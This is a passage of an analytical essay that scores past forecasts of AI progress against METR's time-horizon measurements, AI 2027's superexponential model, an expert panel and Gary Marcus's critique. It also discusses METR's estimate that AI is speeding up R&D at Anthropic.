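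Owen's result supports using measures like the time horizon, which pools many tasks. But it covers only a tenfold increase in compute, and forecasters have extrapolated the time horizon trend much further than that.

### What METR's 2025 trend predicted for 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* projected that AI would reach a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and called this a naive extrapolation. It used a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The paper also reports shorter doubling times of 143 days for models from 2024 alone and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software fixes.

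The table starts each trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025, the longest METR had published by then, and extends it to two later Anthropic models.

| Doubling time | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.1 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 143 days | 5.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 70 days | 30 hours | 55 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | 17.4 hours |

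Extrapolating the headline trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the latest model, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about four. That model was already above the fitted line, which gives an even lower forecast of roughly one hour in February 2026. The 143-day trend was closer but still too low by more than a factor of two, and the 70-day trend was too high by about the same factor. The measured horizons correspond to a doubling time of about 97 days.

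METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. This single measurement rules out the 207-day forecast but not the other two. The Mythos figure is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

In a cleaner test, Malo and colleagues fitted a trend only to leading models released in 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight that came later. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If the trend's growth rate was correct and only its level was too low, that gap would equal nearly two doublings.

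Eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look, because a single error can produce all of them: a slope that is too low puts every later model above the line. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed. The test does show that a forecaster who used all the data available at the end of 2024 would have been too cautious.

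The trend fitted to models since 2023 is projected to reach a 50% horizon of one working week around December 2026, and the trend fitted to models since 2019 would reach it in November 2027. If reports about METR's new task set are right, GPT-6 Astra already had a horizon of about a week in September, three months before the earlier of those dates, although neither trend was fitted to the new tasks.

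The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* projected three scenarios for time horizons: they double every seven months, they double every 3.5 months, or their doubling time lengthens from 3.5 months to seven by the end of 2026. METR's latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, fits the second scenario best so far.

Forecasters who relied on a sudden jump did worse. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings. Applied to a starting horizon of 12 hours, that gave Mythos a 50% horizon of 87 hours, five times METR's later estimate. METR's measurement ceiling leaves some room for doubt about that estimate, but the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours was well within the range METR could measure. The 50% horizons of earlier models were 4 to 11 times their 80% horizons, which would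 put Mythos between 12 and 34 hours. A 50% horizon of 87 hours would require a ratio of 28.

### AI 2027 and doublings that get easier

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, horizons grow superexponentially, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last.

Forecasters who expected time horizons to grow faster than exponentially gave two reasons. Someone who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings may need fewer new skills than earlier ones. Also, an AI that could do everything people can do could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches.

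One branch of their timeline model made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the model's assumption, then

time for *n* doublings = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The total can't exceed 45 months, however many doublings the target requires. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. The first two rows start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the third starts from a horizon a thousand times shorter.

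| Start and target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one working month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to ten working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 0.9 seconds to ten working years | 26.3 | 118 months | 42 months |

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, and the third row illustrates one of its main objections. Under superexponential growth, the starting horizon hardly affects the date, so the forecast depends very little on the measurements it is supposed to be based on. Titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly. Lifland and his colleagues accepted several corrections and revised the model, but they still expected growth to speed up.

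The objection's arithmetic is sound. It shows that the assumed shrinkage of the doubling time determines the result, but it doesn't rule out superexponential growth. Nobody had measured that shrinkage, and Moss's later refit of METR's data couldn't establish it either.

The authors have since changed their estimates of both the doubling time, which they put at 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026, and the horizon an AI would need to automate programming. In the table, raising the required horizon from one month to ten years adds 31 months to the time needed to reach it if the doubling time stays constant, but only 9 months if doublings get shorter.

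By April 2026, after a little over 13 months, the accelerating curve in the table gives an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours and the constant one gives 2 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos. Growth was at least as fast as either curve predicted, but the curves differ too little for one measurement to distinguish between them.

The scenario's chart rose more steeply than that. According to Naam, it showed agents completing tasks several months long by now and more than a year long by the end of 2027. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario expects in two years would take a little over three.

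Mowshowitz reads METR's recent estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving as several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. The AI 2027 team graded the scenario mostly on benchmark scores and company figures up to the end of 2025, so the two assessments cover different periods and quantities.

### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions. In April and May 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours.

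On 8 May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon had by then reached the lower median forecast and nearly reached the higher one, with more than seven months left.

The panel's mistaken forecast implied progress at about METR's long-run pace from 2019 to 2025, although the leading models had already been improving faster than that for a year. The previous best was Opus 4.6, released in February, at just over an hour. Going from there to 3 or 3.5 hours by December takes about one and a half doublings in 11 months, or roughly seven months per doubling. The panellists may have extended the long-run trend or reached the same number by judgement.

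The final error may be larger. Naam infers 80% horizons of six to nine hours for the newest models, about two to three times the panel's medians. These figures are converted from another index, so the panel's year-end forecasts can't be scored until the horizons are measured.

### Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold

Some critics reject the exercise altogether. After METR added Mythos to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, granted for the sake of argument that METR had drawn it carefully, but objected that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". Forecasters worried that METR's tasks had become too easy to measure Mythos's abilities. Marcus replied that this was true only at the 50% success threshold, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%.

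A model with a 50% time horizon of more than 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours is far from replacing the person who checks its work. METR wrote in 2025 that its data were too limited to estimate a 95% horizon with confidence.

The 50% and 80% horizons have moved together, so his claim that the 50% graph gives no information about reliability is too strong. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to 3.1 hours, which is 3.6 doublings in just over 13 months. The 50% horizon doubled about 4.1 times over the same period. The 80% graph looks less dramatic because it sits lower, but its slope is nearly as steep. Someone who had used the 50% trend to predict the growth of the 80% horizon would have been off by only about half a doubling.

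The extension to 99% is a different matter, because nobody has tested the success curve there.

A reader who commented on the essay gave another answer, that a 50% success rate is already valuable where somebody reviews the output, while work that goes straight to a customer needs 95% to 99.9%. On this view, the 50% trend can be used to forecast how useful a supervised assistant will be, but forecasting when it can work unsupervised requires a different trend.

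Marcus also accuses extrapolators of the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double its weight in four months, but a seven-pound baby that kept doing so would pass a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. We can reject that projection because we know roughly how much adults weigh. Nobody knows the comparable limit for AI, and growth that follows an S-curve gives little warning before it slows. Marcus names possible limits, including energy, chips and problems whose answers a program can't verify, but he doesn't say when any of them would take effect, so this part of his argument can't be scored as a forecast.

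His one numerical forecast was a "strong intuition" that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of how much online work AI can complete. The forecast concerns finished work instead of task length, and checking it would bear directly on his main point.

### METR's study of Anthropic

All of these forecasts except the superexponential ones assume a constant doubling time. After the release of Mythos, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to say whether the pace had changed. Mythos was one data point, and its result could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

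METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence since then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

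The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
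| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The third row matters most for a forecast of the whole field. METR says it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier for a while, then has to slow to the frontier's pace.

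METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, which answers Todd's main worry, at least for Anthropic. It guesses, with wide uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a company that now moves at twice its old pace would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

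The staff's estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Even if the polls were accurate, a company where AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged would get only about 1.8 times as much done.

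Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them.

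A forecaster should therefore use the wide range, 1.3 to 3, and treat the 1.9 as one measurement on an index that covers easily verified tasks. The estimate still surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Whether the spending explains the speed-up

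According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano take a different view. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on researchers, experiments, data and running AI agents. When agents write research code, the economists count the money spent on them as spending, while METR counts their work as AI's contribution, and both descriptions can be true.

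The difference matters when spending stops growing. Suppose a company's doubling time has fallen from six months to three, so it improves twice as fast as before, and growth in spending accounts for half of the extra speed. If spending levels off, the company would slow to 1.5 times its old pace, and its doubling time would rise to four months. If AI accounts for all of the extra speed and keeps improving, the doubling time would keep shrinking. Neither explanation is good enough yet to settle which of these outcomes a forecaster should assume.

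The public horizon data allow a partial check on a fixed doubling time:

- The seven-month doubling time is no longer a good guide. Every leading model since 2024 has beaten it.
- A constant doubling time of three to four months since 2024 still fits. The horizons from February 2025 to April 2026 imply 97 days, and METR's latest reported figure is about 110.
- Anthropic's models alone show a mild speed-up. Their 50% horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and every 78 days from there to Mythos Preview.

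The last comparison gives a ratio of nearly one and a half, inside METR's range, but its second half depends on one measurement beyond the limit of the tasks. If horizons across the field had grown twice as fast after October 2025, METR's latest doubling time should be closer to two months than to three and a half. Either the speed-up is largely Anthropic's, or the index and the horizon don't move together as closely as Naam's conversion assumes. For the next few months, a constant doubling time of about 100 days is the better default forecast, with an accelerating curve included in the interval around it.

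### Errors about capability and errors about dependable use

Putting the misses in doublings makes them comparable. The last row compares a benchmark-style projection with what agents do inside companies.

| Projection | Forecast | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 207-day trend, 50% horizon in April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 17.4 hours | 2.2 too low |
| METR's 143-day trend, same date | 7.1 hours | 17.4 hours | 1.3 too low |
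| Malo and colleagues' 2023–2024 trend, eight later models | | 3.6 times the forecast (median) | 1.8 too low |
| Forecasting AI Futures, Mythos Preview | 87 hours | 17.4 hours | 2.3 too high |
| AI 2027, 80% horizon on companies' real work | | less than a hundredth of the forecast | over 6.6 too high |

Whether capability forecasts were too high or too low depended on the method. Trends fitted to long records came out one to two doublings too low, and the panel's forecast seems to have done the same. Forecasts that built in a recent or expected speed-up came out too high. The rows aren't independent. Three are scored partly against the same Mythos measurement, so a single revision by METR would change all three. The low bias also comes from a period when growth happened to speed up, so a forecaster who corrects for it by adding two doublings to every projection will be wrong once growth slows.

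Forecasts of dependable use have larger errors, and most are overestimates. Naam calculates that the horizons in AI 2027 are more than 100 times what agents manage on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. The gap between benchmarks and real work accounts for about five doublings of that error, or a factor of about 32, so even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would have been off by that much. The scenario's faster curve accounts for the remaining factor of about three. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned of such a gap.

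METR also argued in its 2025 paper that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would handle many software tasks of days or weeks within a decade. At 207 days per doubling, an error that large would push back the forecast date by 23 months, which is short compared with a decade. METR had some evidence for allowing this margin. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. Agents also improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that the measurements mainly misstate how long a real task agents can handle, rather than how fast that length is growing. There are hints in OpenAI's later records that the gap may be widening at 80% success as well.

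In May 2025 Ord predicted that agents would take 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time, because the 50% and 80% horizons were about two doublings apart and each doubling took seven months. This was nearly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026, a little less than 12 months later.

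Both parts of the reasoning were well off. Horizons doubled about every three months instead of every seven, which should have brought the date forward to the late summer of 2025. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also widened, from a factor of 4 to a factor of 11, so agents needed about three and a half doublings to close it. The errors about capability and reliability cancelled out. A forecaster who records only whether the date was right would miss both errors, and would be badly wrong the next time the doubling time or the gap changed without the other.
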